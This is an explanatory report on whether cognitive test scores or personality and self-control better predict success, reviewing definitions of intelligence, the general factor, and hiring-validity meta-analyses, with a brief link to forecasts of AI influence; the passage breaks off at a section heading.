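# Do Cognitive Test Scores or Broader Traits Predict Who Achieves Their Goals?

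## What the question means and how the traits are measured

Cognitive tests are standard sets of problems in reasoning, vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and spatial skill. Psychologists have given them to schoolchildren, recruits and job applicants for more than a century. People with higher scores tend to do better at school and at work and to live longer, though there are many exceptions. Personality, social skill, health and a person's starting position also affect who gets ahead, and researchers disagree about how much each improves on predictions from test scores alone. The answer matters to employers and armies because they select people. It also matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), who often use a system's intelligence to predict how much power it would gain.

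### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In one sense of the word, an intelligent agent is one that achieves its goals in many different circumstances. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found that these definitions often described an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal and adapts when goals or environments change. They summarized these features by defining intelligence as how well an agent can achieve goals across many different environments. Their definition does not specify what produces the success. In a fuller treatment, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and they allow that capacities humans lack could have the same effect.

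In the other, narrower sense, intelligence is what an intelligence test measures. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and cynics have quoted him since. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, point out that Boring meant this only as a starting point for someone who did not yet know the research findings.

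Two older definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection show how much the senses of intelligence differ. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which implies that the ability has other parts. Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, wanted a measure of intelligence to exclude the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry. A score that meets Burt's standard therefore deliberately leaves out some of what helps people achieve their goals.

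In this report, "goal-achieving ability" refers to how well an agent reaches a wide range of real-world goals by any means available to it. "Cognitive ability" refers to what tests of reasoning and of verbal, spatial and numerical skill measure.

The distinction between cognitive ability and goal-achieving ability matters most for predictions about influence, meaning the power to change what other people do or how resources are used. Almost by definition, an agent with more goal-achieving ability will gain more influence if it seeks it. Whether an agent with more cognitive ability will do so is an empirical question. Predicting great power from high test performance therefore requires evidence that one leads to the other, and the philosopher Magnus Vinding criticises forecasts about superhuman AI for omitting it. Language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson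 and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that solving such puzzles correlates at best with one kind of broader capacity in one species, and that a machine's score does not establish that it can respond flexibly to real-world situations.

Goal-achieving ability has a difficulty of its own, which is that nobody can measure it without deciding which goals and environments count. Legg and Hutter's formal version makes the decision explicit. They define the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π as a weighted sum over environments μ:

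Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and w is that environment's weight, which is larger for simpler environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and decisions across many environments but rejects using simplicity to set the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that any set of weights would be arbitrary. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace such disputes to a deeper disagreement between realists, who see intelligence as a single capacity that can rank all systems, and pluralists, who see it as many capacities tied to particular surroundings. The human studies avoid the problem by measuring one outcome at a time, such as earnings or military rank,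 and none of them observes the ability to achieve goals as a whole.

### How cognitive tests work

The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had 30 short tasks close to everyday life, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. Binet compared each child's result with those of others the same age, and the results predicted school performance well. Lewis Terman at Stanford adapted the test for American children, and David Wechsler, who thought it relied too heavily on language, later added non-verbal problems such as completing pictures and assembling objects. John Raven tried to reduce the influence of culture further with a test of abstract patterns, in which the test-taker picks the shape that continues a series.

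Most of the work in making a cognitive test is choosing the questions. According to *Binet's Error*, a paper on the logic of these tests, a question's difficulty is the proportion of people who get it right, and a usable test needs questions whose difficulty is systematic. Test makers then convert the number of correct answers into a scale. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally a child's mental age divided by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. That method never made sense for adults. Modern IQ scores show a person's position relative to a reference group, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The standard deviation is the usual unit of distance from the average, and about 16 per cent of people score more than one SD above the average.

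An IQ score therefore shows a person's position in a group. The scale has no natural zero, so someone with an IQ of 150 does not have one and a half times the ability of someone with 100. Legg and Hutter rejected this relative scale for machines because machines may differ by orders of magnitude and the comparison group keeps changing.

Cognitive test scores are stable over time. Psychologists check this by testing the same people twice and computing the correlation (r), a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites earlier studies that found retest correlations of about 0.94 over three months at age 15, and of 0.81 to 0.84 over six years for children first tested at 9 or 12. Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*,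 gave 255 young adults 24 cognitive tasks twice, two weeks apart, and found adequate to high reliability. Deary and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and scores at about age 80.

Most tests set one-off problems, so they measure what a person can already do rather than how well they learn. Someone who learns fast but had little schooling may therefore score below their capacity. Legg and Hutter note that tests of learning, in which an examiner gives feedback after each attempt, remain costly and little used.

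### What the general factor is

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even very different ones. In his data, classics correlated 0.83 with French and 0.63 with music. Later work has found the same pattern almost everywhere. John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test results from the twentieth century and found positive correlations among the tests in every set, including those from researchers who had claimed to find no general ability.

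The general factor, or g, summarizes this pattern. Statisticians typically calculate it by finding the weighted sum of all the test scores that captures as much of the differences among people as possible. Deary and colleagues report that g accounts for around 40 per cent of those differences when people of widely varying ability take a varied set of tests. The rest comes from broad skills such as memory or speed, skills specific to one test, and error, which includes the effect of having a good day.

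Deary and colleagues reject the claim that the statistical method itself produces g, a claim made by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose book *The Mismeasure of Man* attacked intelligence testing. The method will extract a leading component from any data, but it does not force every test to correlate positively with every other. They add that when the same people take two different sets of tests, their g scores from the two sets correlate highly, so their ranking does not depend much on who chose the questions.

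Psychologists have not settled what causes the correlations. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) describe two possibilities. g could be like temperature, which makes a set of thermometers agree because it causes all their readings. Or it could be like an economic index, which summarises numbers that move together but causes none of them. If g is like temperature, it should correspond to some property of the brain, and van der Maas and colleagues observe that a century of research has brought no agreement on what that property is.

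One rival account holds that any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and that this overlap alone makes the scores correlate. Its critics reply that some very narrow tests track g closely, and that brain damage can destroy one skill while sparing others. Another account, called mutualism, starts from the way abilities help one another to grow: a larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to learn words. Van der Maas and colleagues write it with an equation from ecology:

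dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Ability i has a present level xᵢ, a growth rate aᵢ and a ceiling Kᵢ. The first term describes growth towards the ceiling, and the second adds the help from every other ability j, with strength Mᵢⱼ. Even when the ceilings are unrelated, so that there is no common source of talent, the adult abilities end up positively correlated. In the simplest case, where all the abilities help each other equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single general factor, so test correlations alone cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct. Van der Maas helped develop this theory and has defended it against the objection that g is already stable at age three, so he has a stake in it, but the mathematical equivalence holds regardless.

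The cause of g matters little for predicting how people will do. It matters more for proposals to raise g, because if g is only an index, there is no single thing to raise. Total scores can also rise while g weakens. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that Austrian scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among the parts of the test weakened. The human pattern may not hold for systems with a different history, so separate data are needed to determine whether scores on AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to grade AI models, share a common factor.

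Scott Alexander's essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends g by comparing intelligence with physical strength. Verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and grip strength in the two hands correlates at 0.76. People find the word "strong" useful without believing in an essence of strength. The comparison is a fair defence of g as a summary of mental skills, but it does not extend to everything else that helps a person succeed. Deary and colleagues also call g "far from being all that matters".

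### How researchers measure personality and self-control

The term "non-cognitive traits" usually refers to personality, motivation, self-control and social skill. The standard way to describe personality is with the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). A typical questionnaire lists short statements about behaviour, and people mark how well each one describes them.

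Such answers can mislead because people may present themselves favourably or judge themselves by different standards. The second problem is called reference bias. *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* reports that pupils at sought-after American charter schools did not rate themselves as more self-disciplined than other pupils, even though they and their parents reported more minutes of homework. A plausible explanation is that having hard-working classmates raised their standard for self-discipline. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest, partly as a joke, that how tidily someone handles a paper questionnaire may reveal more about their conscientiousness than their answers do.

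Self-report is also a poor substitute for cognitive tests. Herreen and Zajac (2017), in *The Reliability and Validity of a Self-Report Measure of Cognitive Abilities*, asked 93 healthy adults aged 52 to 82 to rate their abilities and then tested them. The ratings matched the tests for acquired knowledge but not for reasoning or visual skill, and they reflected personality more than performance.

Having someone else rate a person can remove part of the problem. Parents and teachers fill in questionnaires about children, and some institutions use interviews, as the Swedish military did when its psychologists rated conscripts. A judge who has seen hundreds of people applies a more consistent standard. However, *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* points out that reports by parents and teachers can still be biased.

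Behavioural tasks measure self-control by observing what people do. Researchers offer a small reward now or a larger one later, or time people's responses to see how well they ignore a distraction. These tasks avoid reference bias, but they have performed poorly as measures of individuals. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* describes them as often unreliable and only weakly correlated with questionnaires. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, a purpose-built task correlated just 0.19 with people's ratings of their own self-control, and the conventional tasks showed no significant relation. This is partly because psychologists designed many of these tasks to compare experimental conditions, and van der Maas and colleagues note that a much less reliable instrument is adequate for that purpose. Questionnaires also predict real-world outcomes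 better than the tasks do, according to *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*. When the outcome is also self-reported, some of that advantage may come from people's habits in answering questions.

Noise of this kind weakens correlations in a predictable way. If errors are random, the correlation that a study observes equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities:

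r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of trait × reliability of outcome)

Suppose two traits each have a true correlation of 0.4 with job success, and the measure of success has a reliability of 0.8. If a good cognitive test with a reliability of 0.9 measures the first trait, the observed correlation will be about 0.34. If a crude behavioural task with a reliability of 0.5 measures the second, it will be about 0.25. The cognitive trait then seems to account for almost twice as much of the differences in success, though the gap comes entirely from the instruments. Comparisons between IQ and personality therefore tend to favour IQ. Researchers can use the formula in reverse to correct for noise, but this doesn't correct for bias such as shifting standards, and an employer who has only the noisy score can predict success only as well as the lower correlation allows.

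### What a correlation predicts

Correlations between test scores and later life outcomes vary widely. Deary and colleagues cite values of up to 0.8 between scores at age 11 and national examination results at 16, and of 0.15 to 0.2 between childhood scores and mortality. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the outcome's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that the predictor explains, so a correlation of 0.3 means 9 per cent is explained and one of 0.4 means 16 per cent.

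A worked example makes these percentages easier to picture. Suppose that a trait and an outcome both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that their average relation is a straight line, and that individuals scatter equally around it at every point. People who are 2 SD above average on the trait will then average 2r SD above the mean on the outcome. With r = 0.3, that is 0.6 SD, which is higher than about 73 per cent of the population. About a quarter of these high scorers will still fall below the mean on the outcome, because individuals vary a great deal around the group's average.

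The same calculation can estimate the average trait score of the most successful people. The top 1 per cent on the outcome score at least 2.33 SD above its mean, and average 2.67 SD above it. Their expected trait score is therefore 2.67r SD above the trait's mean, or 0.8 SD at r = 0.3 and 1.07 SD at r = 0.4. If the trait is IQ, they would average about 112 at the lower correlation and 116 at the higher.

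| Correlation (r) | Variance explained | Average outcome of people 2 SD above the mean on the trait | Their chance of reaching the top 1% on the outcome | Average trait score of the top 1% on the outcome | The same as an IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | +0.4 SD | 2.5% | +0.53 SD | 108 |
| 0.3 | 9% | +0.6 SD | 3.5% | +0.80 SD | 112 |
| 0.4 | 16% | +0.8 SD | 4.8% | +1.07 SD | 116 |
| 0.5 | 25% | +1.0 SD | 6.3% | +1.33 SD | 120 |

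The row for r = 0.3 can make intelligence seem either unimportant or important to success. The most successful people are, on average, only moderately bright, and 96 or 97 of every 100 people with an IQ of 130 never reach the top 1 per cent for success. Yet they are almost five times as likely to reach it as people with an IQ of 100, whose chance is about 0.7 per cent. Alexander makes a similar point about Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, whose IQ score of 135 was remarkably ordinary for the best player in the world but still in the top 1 per cent of the population.

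Real outcomes do not always fit the assumptions. Incomes have a long upper tail, so economists often work with logarithms or ranks. A correlation that holds across the middle of the range may also weaken at the top. The figures in the table are a baseline for comparison with actual data on very successful people.

### Being needed and explaining differences

A correlation describes differences within a particular group. Nearly every surgeon has two working hands, so hands explain almost none of the difference between good and mediocre surgeons, although no surgeon could operate without them. In a related example, Van der Maas and colleagues say that the amount of training may explain why some people play chess better than others, but it explains almost nothing about how a person plays.

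All healthy adults share a great deal of cognitive ability that chimpanzees and cows lack. Studies of humans cannot detect how much this shared ability contributes to success, because it does not vary among the people in the sample, so a weak correlation between IQ and success is limited in what it can show. A correlation of 0.3 between IQ and earnings shows how earnings tend to differ between people 15 or 30 IQ points apart in one society, but it does not show that thinking contributes 9 per cent to what people achieve.

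The same applies to the means people use to act on their thinking. Most adults in the same country have a body, legal standing, a bank account and some people who trust them, so these things explain little of why some adults achieve more than others. An agent without them might accomplish very little, however well it reasoned. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the extreme example of a language model on a server in a desert without power. Correlations found in humans can therefore overstate or understate how much a trait matters for an agent outside the human range.

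A correlation between test scores and income does not show that higher scores cause higher income, because parents' wealth or a long education may raise both. Deary and colleagues judge that parental status has a relatively small separate effect on a child's later status, but they are unsure how far education is just a proxy for earlier intelligence.

### Income, rank and patents as measures of success

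Most studies use outcomes that appear in official records, such as income, rank in an organisation or number of patents held, which are imperfect measures of whether people achieve their own goals. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes one by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who describes successful intelligence as skill in attaining whatever one wants in life and mentions good grades, basketball and acting as examples of what different people want. A gifted mathematician who prefers a modest university salary to a job in financial trading has not failed, but she weakens the correlation between ability and success in a study of earnings. Other errors strengthen that correlation. Where universities and employers select by test, a high score raises income partly by getting people admitted or hired, whatever they could have done without it.

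Income and rank are closer to measures of influence than patents are, because they give a person control over resources or people, which a patent may not. Researchers could instead ask people whether they have reached their own goals, but that would bring back reference bias, because an ambitious person may report failure at a level that a less ambitious one would call success.

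## Hiring tests and job performance

Job performance is a narrower kind of success than income or rank, because it covers only how well people do the work they were hired for. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century because employers want to know which applicants to choose. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of this research and estimated the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) estimated it at 0.31. The two estimates draw on some of the same studies, and a single statistical correction accounts for about three-quarters of the gap.

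### How cognitive tests came to lead the ranking

Early studies of the same test in what looked like the same job often found very different correlations between scores and job performance. By the 1940s many psychologists believed that subtle differences between workplaces changed how well a test predicted performance. From 1977 Schmidt and Hunter argued that most of the variation was due to chance, because a typical study covered only 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation is 0.25 and each study has 50 employees, about one study in three will report a figure below 0.12 or above 0.38 by chance. They proposed using meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and corrects the average for known distortions.

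The figure of 0.51 comes from Hunter's meta-analysis for the US Department of Labor. It covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 civilian jobs who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service developed. The figure applies to the 62 per cent of American jobs that were of medium complexity, such as skilled manual work and senior clerical work.

Of the 19 methods that Schmidt and Hunter compared, work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job, had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.54. Cognitive tests and structured interviews both reached 0.51. However, cognitive tests were cheap and worked for applicants with no experience. They were also the best predictor of how much people learned in job training, with a correlation of 0.56. Schmidt and Hunter therefore treated every other method as a supplement to cognitive tests and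 asked how much it improved the prediction.

The most useful supplement to a cognitive test was an integrity test, a questionnaire that employers use to avoid hiring people who will steal, fight or drink at work. Its correlation with performance was only 0.41, but its scores were unrelated to cognitive ability, so we can add the shares of variance that the two tests explained: 0.51² + 0.41² = 0.43. The square root of that sum, 0.65, is the pair's combined correlation with performance. *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (Schmidt, 2016) extended the comparison to 31 methods and again found that a cognitive test worked best alongside an integrity test or a structured interview.

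### What counts as performance

Most of these studies measure performance by a supervisor's rating of the employee, though some use sales or production records. Supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Sackett and colleagues cite estimates of 0.52 and 0.60 for the reliability of a single supervisor's rating, which is roughly the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. Correcting for this noise raises the observed correlation between test scores and ratings by 39 per cent if the reliability is 0.52 and by 29 per cent if it is 0.60. Researchers do not correct for noise in the test scores.

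The correction leaves in place any bias that supervisors share, such as favouring people who are pleasant to work with. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may leave out part of performance and that researchers know little about what ratings measure. They were responding to Cucina and Hayes, who had pointed out that cognitive ability predicts handgun shooting skill better than it predicts supervisors' overall ratings. A weak correlation with ratings may therefore understate how much cognitive ability helps people do their work.

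### How range restriction works

Suppose a firm tests 100 applicants, hires the 50 with the highest scores, and a year later compares those scores with supervisors' ratings. Because the low scorers are missing, the standard deviation of the employees' scores is only 60 per cent of the applicants'. Other influences on performance, such as effort or health, still vary about as much as before. The test therefore explains a smaller share of the differences in performance among employees than it would have among all applicants, and this effect, called range restriction, makes the observed correlation too low.

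The standard correction assumes a straight-line relation between test scores and performance, with equal scatter at every level. Let the employees' performance have a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation observed among them. Test scores then account for r² of the variance and everything else for 1 − r². If the applicants' scores have a standard deviation u times as large, the part due to test scores grows to u²r² among applicants, while the rest stays at 1 − r². Dividing u²r² by the new total and taking the square root gives the corrected correlation:

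r_c = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.25 and u = 1.5, the numerator is 0.375 and the denominator is about 1.04, so the corrected correlation is about 0.36.

Hunter started from an observed correlation of 0.28 in medium-complexity jobs. Correcting for the unreliability of ratings raised it to 0.36. He then corrected for range restriction with a u of 1.5, which gives about 0.50 by this formula, though his published result is 0.51.

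The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but u is hard to establish. Any study can report how much its employees' scores vary, but far fewer can do the same for applicants, because most researchers test people who already work at the firm, long after it has turned the other applicants away.

### The case that researchers overcorrected

Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had taken u from the few studies that reported it and applied it to many others for which it was inappropriate. A 2003 European meta-analysis by Salgado and colleagues covered 120 studies, but only 20 of them reported u. The average was 1.61, and correcting all 120 studies by that amount, as well as correcting for ratings, raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. But in 78 per cent of the studies, the people tested were current employees, whom the firms had usually chosen by some method other than the test.

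An interview, for example, narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also score well. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues found between two different kinds of selection method was about 0.5. If a firm hires the best 30 per cent of applicants by a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the employees' scores still vary 90 per cent as much as the applicants' did. That makes u about 1.11, and correcting for it raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to only about 0.28.

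Some reviewers had also estimated u from the share of applicants a firm hired, as though it had chosen them by the test alone. This method can overestimate u. At 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62 per cent of applicants on average, it would imply a u of 1.54 for SAT scores, but the measured value was 1.2.

None of the employers in Hunter's studies had used GATB scores to hire. He had no data on applicants, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores to estimate the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a u of 1.5 would require firms to have hired by a method that correlated at least 0.8 with the GATB and rejected about 19 in 20 applicants. They considered this implausible and made no correction for range restriction in these studies.

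Removing that correction lowers Hunter's figure from 0.51 back to 0.36, and including jobs at every level of complexity lowers it further to 0.32. Sackett and colleagues then averaged this with three other estimates, weighting each by its number of participants: 0.27 from 264 later GATB studies, and 0.40 and 0.28 from two European meta-analyses. The weighted average was 0.31.

### The replies and Sackett's answer

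Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, objected that Sackett and colleagues had reasoned about how much range restriction ought to exist instead of measuring it. They wrote that employers often retest staff with a test they already use for hiring, and that scores can also bunch together because firms dismiss weak employees, promote strong ones and lose top candidates to other offers. They pointed out that Hunter had used the standard deviations recorded for each group of employees. They also rejected the argument that leaving out a doubtful correction is safer, arguing that a deliberately low estimate is still wrong.

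Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also challenged the decision not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction. According to Sackett and colleagues, Oh's team accepted that restriction tends to be smaller when a firm has not used the test to hire, but thought severe restriction more likely than Sackett's team did. Sackett and colleagues replied that they favour correcting whenever a study supplies the necessary data. They agreed that severe restriction can occur but doubted that it was typical of the studies in these reviews.

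The two sides also disagreed about older comparisons of study designs. Ones and Viswesvaran cited evidence that cognitive tests show similar correlations in applicants and current employees, which suggests that the range of scores is similarly restricted in both groups. Sackett and colleagues answered that such comparisons must separate firms that hired by the test from firms that did not. A 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues, which made this separation, found an average correlation of 0.34 in current employees, 0.30 in applicants whose scores the firm had ignored, and 0.26 in applicants whom the firm had chosen by the test. One would expect this pattern if hiring by the test restricts the range most.

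The best evidence on Hunter's u comes from actual test scores. Sackett's team had the raw data from the later GATB studies, which covered about 38,000 people. They repeated Hunter's method, then reduced the pooled standard deviation by 10 per cent because earlier work had found that scores vary about that much less among applicants for a particular job than across the whole workforce. This gave a u of 1.06. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) had re-examined hundreds of technical reports behind Hunter's studies and found less restriction than he had. With the same 10 per cent reduction, their result implies a u of about 1.16.

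Applying the formula to Hunter's 0.36 shows how much depends on this choice:

| Source of u | u | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No range restriction | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Later GATB studies | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Reanalysis of the technical reports | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| Hunter's value, reduced by 10 per cent | 1.35 | 0.46 |
| Hunter's value | 1.50 | 0.50 |

These measurements suggest that 0.51 is too high, but that making no correction gives a figure slightly too low. The formula may also undercorrect when firms have hired by some other method, and the critics prefer a version designed for that case. But when Sackett and colleagues combined the less favourable estimate of rating reliability with the most indirect restriction they thought plausible, their overall figure for cognitive tests rose only from 0.31 to 0.36.

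### Studies from this century

Hunter's data are more than 40 years old, and the link may have changed since. At a conference in 2022, Griebe, Sackett and colleagues presented a meta-analysis of 114 studies published since 2000. They found a correlation of 0.24 after correcting for unreliable ratings but not for range restriction. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues suggested that the link may have weakened because there are now fewer manufacturing jobs and work depends more on dealing with people. Ones and Viswesvaran thought it more likely that the link had strengthened, because jobs have become more complex and require more learning.

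Ones and Viswesvaran also suspected that the sample was biased. Researchers who want to promote a new test often compare it with a cognitive test, and they may be more likely to publish when the cognitive test does badly. To check this, Sackett and colleagues added studies and compared three groups, those that found an advantage for a new test, those that looked for one but didn't find it, and those that didn't look. The correlations did not differ among the groups, and unpublished studies from consultants gave similar results to published ones. Sackett and colleagues called this check preliminary, so the 0.24 estimate is less well supported than the older figures, which rest on fully reported data.

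The disagreement continued with *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports the continued use of these tests in hiring and admissions. Several of the critics, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, were co-authors.

### Interviews, work samples and personality

Sackett and colleagues also re-estimated how well the other methods predict job performance. The last column below gives their upper estimate, which assumes less reliable ratings and the largest amount of indirect range restriction they considered plausible.

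| Method | Observed | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Work sample | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Cognitive test | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Integrity test | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.31 | not given |
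| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Years of experience | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Structured interviews predict job performance best, even before any correction. Every applicant answers the same questions, usually based on an analysis of the job, and the interviewer scores each answer. These interviews have been studied less than cognitive tests, with about 8,000 participants compared with about 89,000, and their results vary more from one employer to another.

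Structured interviews, work samples, job knowledge tests and biographical questionnaires partly measure the results of cognitive ability, along with experience and motivation. Their lead over cognitive tests therefore does not show that personality matters more than cognitive ability. Scores correlate with cognitive ability at 0.30 for structured interviews, 0.38 for work samples, 0.48 for job knowledge tests and about 0.50 for biographical questionnaires. People who learn quickly tend to know more about their work, and some interviews test that knowledge. Work samples and job knowledge tests are also of little use for applicants who have never done the job.

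The revised figures for work samples and conscientiousness fell mainly because newer meta-analyses found weaker correlations; range restriction contributed little to the drop. Adding "at work" to a conscientiousness questionnaire, or telling people to answer about their behaviour at work, raises its correlation with job performance from 0.19 to 0.25, perhaps because some people are careful at work but not at home.

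The figure for integrity tests is the least certain of these. It averages two meta-analyses of similar size, which found 0.44 and 0.18. Sackett and a colleague examined both and could not explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, integrity tests predict performance about as well as conscientiousness questionnaires, which would make sense because integrity tests mostly measure conscientiousness.

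### Job complexity

Hunter found that cognitive tests predicted performance much better in complex jobs than in simple ones. The last column below removes his range restriction correction, assuming that u was 1.5 at every level of job complexity.

| Type of job | Hunter's estimate | Without the range restriction correction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Complex technical | 0.56 | 0.41 |
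| Medium complexity | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The gradient remains without the correction, and the true gradient may be steeper. Sackett and colleagues cite a study that found a rating reliability of 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones, where good work is harder for supervisors to judge. Using the same reliability for every job therefore understates the correlation in complex jobs.

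Output also varies more between workers in complex jobs. Schmidt and Hunter report that the standard deviation of output is 19 per cent of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32 per cent in skilled jobs and 48 per cent in managerial and professional jobs. A good manager therefore outperforms an average manager by much more than a good labourer outperforms an average labourer, and test scores predict more of the difference between managers.

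### What holds under either set of corrections

Cognitive tests predict job performance better than conscientiousness questionnaires, unstructured interviews and years of experience in both the 1998 and the revised estimates. In both, they explain about 2.7 times as much of the variance in performance as conscientiousness does. Measuring both traits still improves the prediction, because cognitive ability and conscientiousness are nearly unrelated. On the revised figures, the two measures together would have a correlation with performance of about 0.36, compared with 0.31 for the cognitive test alone.

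Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance exceeds 0.13 in about 90 per cent of settings. But even a correlation of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the differences in performance unexplained.

If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.51, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better performer 67 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.31, this falls to 60 per cent. A firm that fills skilled jobs with the top-scoring half of its applicants would get about 13 per cent more output per person than one that hires at random if the correlation is 0.51, and about 8 per cent more if it is 0.31.

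All these figures compare people who apply for the same job. Applicants for an engineering post have usually passed years of exams, so they differ less in cognitive ability than the whole workforce does, and the test would predict performance better if anyone could apply. The effect seems modest in the later GATB data. Employees' test scores in those studies varied about 18 per cent more across all jobs than within a single job, and allowing for this would raise the correlation from 0.27 to about 0.31.

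## Personality, self-control and life outcomes

Hiring studies miss much of what happens before people apply for a job, including how far they get at school. Long-running surveys fill part of this gap. Researchers give people cognitive tests and ask about their personality, then record their education, earnings and health. Four economists concluded from such surveys in 2016 that personality generally predicts important life outcomes better than IQ does. Two other researchers used some of the same data in 2022 and concluded that intelligence predicts success much better than personality.

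### The claim that grades and tests reflect personality

In *What Grades and Achievement Tests Measure*, Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues (2016) questioned the common use of school grades and achievement tests as measures of intelligence. Achievement tests cover learned material such as vocabulary and arithmetic. One example is the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which the American military gives to recruits. Borghans and colleagues argued that motivated children learn more and conscientious people take tests more seriously, so the scores partly reflect personality.

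The study used four data sets. One came from 347 pupils at a Dutch secondary school. The British Cohort Study followed some 17,000 children born in one week of April 1970. The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79) followed 12,686 young Americans, but only 877 had all the IQ and personality scores needed for the analysis of grades and achievement tests. MIDUS, a survey of American adults, provided data on 2,298 people aged 30 to 60 but had no grades or achievement tests.

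| Correlation between | Dutch school | British cohort | NLSY79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ and achievement test | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| IQ and grades | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Personality and achievement test | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Personality and grades | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Borghans and colleagues concluded that personality matters more, relative to IQ, for grades than for achievement tests. In these data, that is because IQ correlates less strongly with grades. Personality itself correlates slightly less with grades than with achievement scores in all three columns. German research reported in *Beyond Competencies* (2022) found a clearer difference. The full Big Five explained 5 to 18 per cent of the variance in ninth-graders' grades but only 3 to 6 per cent in their standardised test scores.

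In MIDUS, the Big Five explained much more of the variance in adults' wages and health than IQ did. In the British data, personality predicted every outcome at least as well as IQ did. IQ at age 10 explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in wages at 38, less than self-esteem, antisocial behaviour, neuroticism and a belief in one's control over events explained together. Once Borghans and colleagues included grades, IQ added almost no explanatory power. In the NLSY79, however, IQ predicted wages, welfare receipt and physical health at 40 better than personality did, while personality better predicted mental health and voting. Borghans and colleagues made no causal claims, and they noted that most of the variation remained unexplained in every case.

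### The reanalysis that put intelligence ahead

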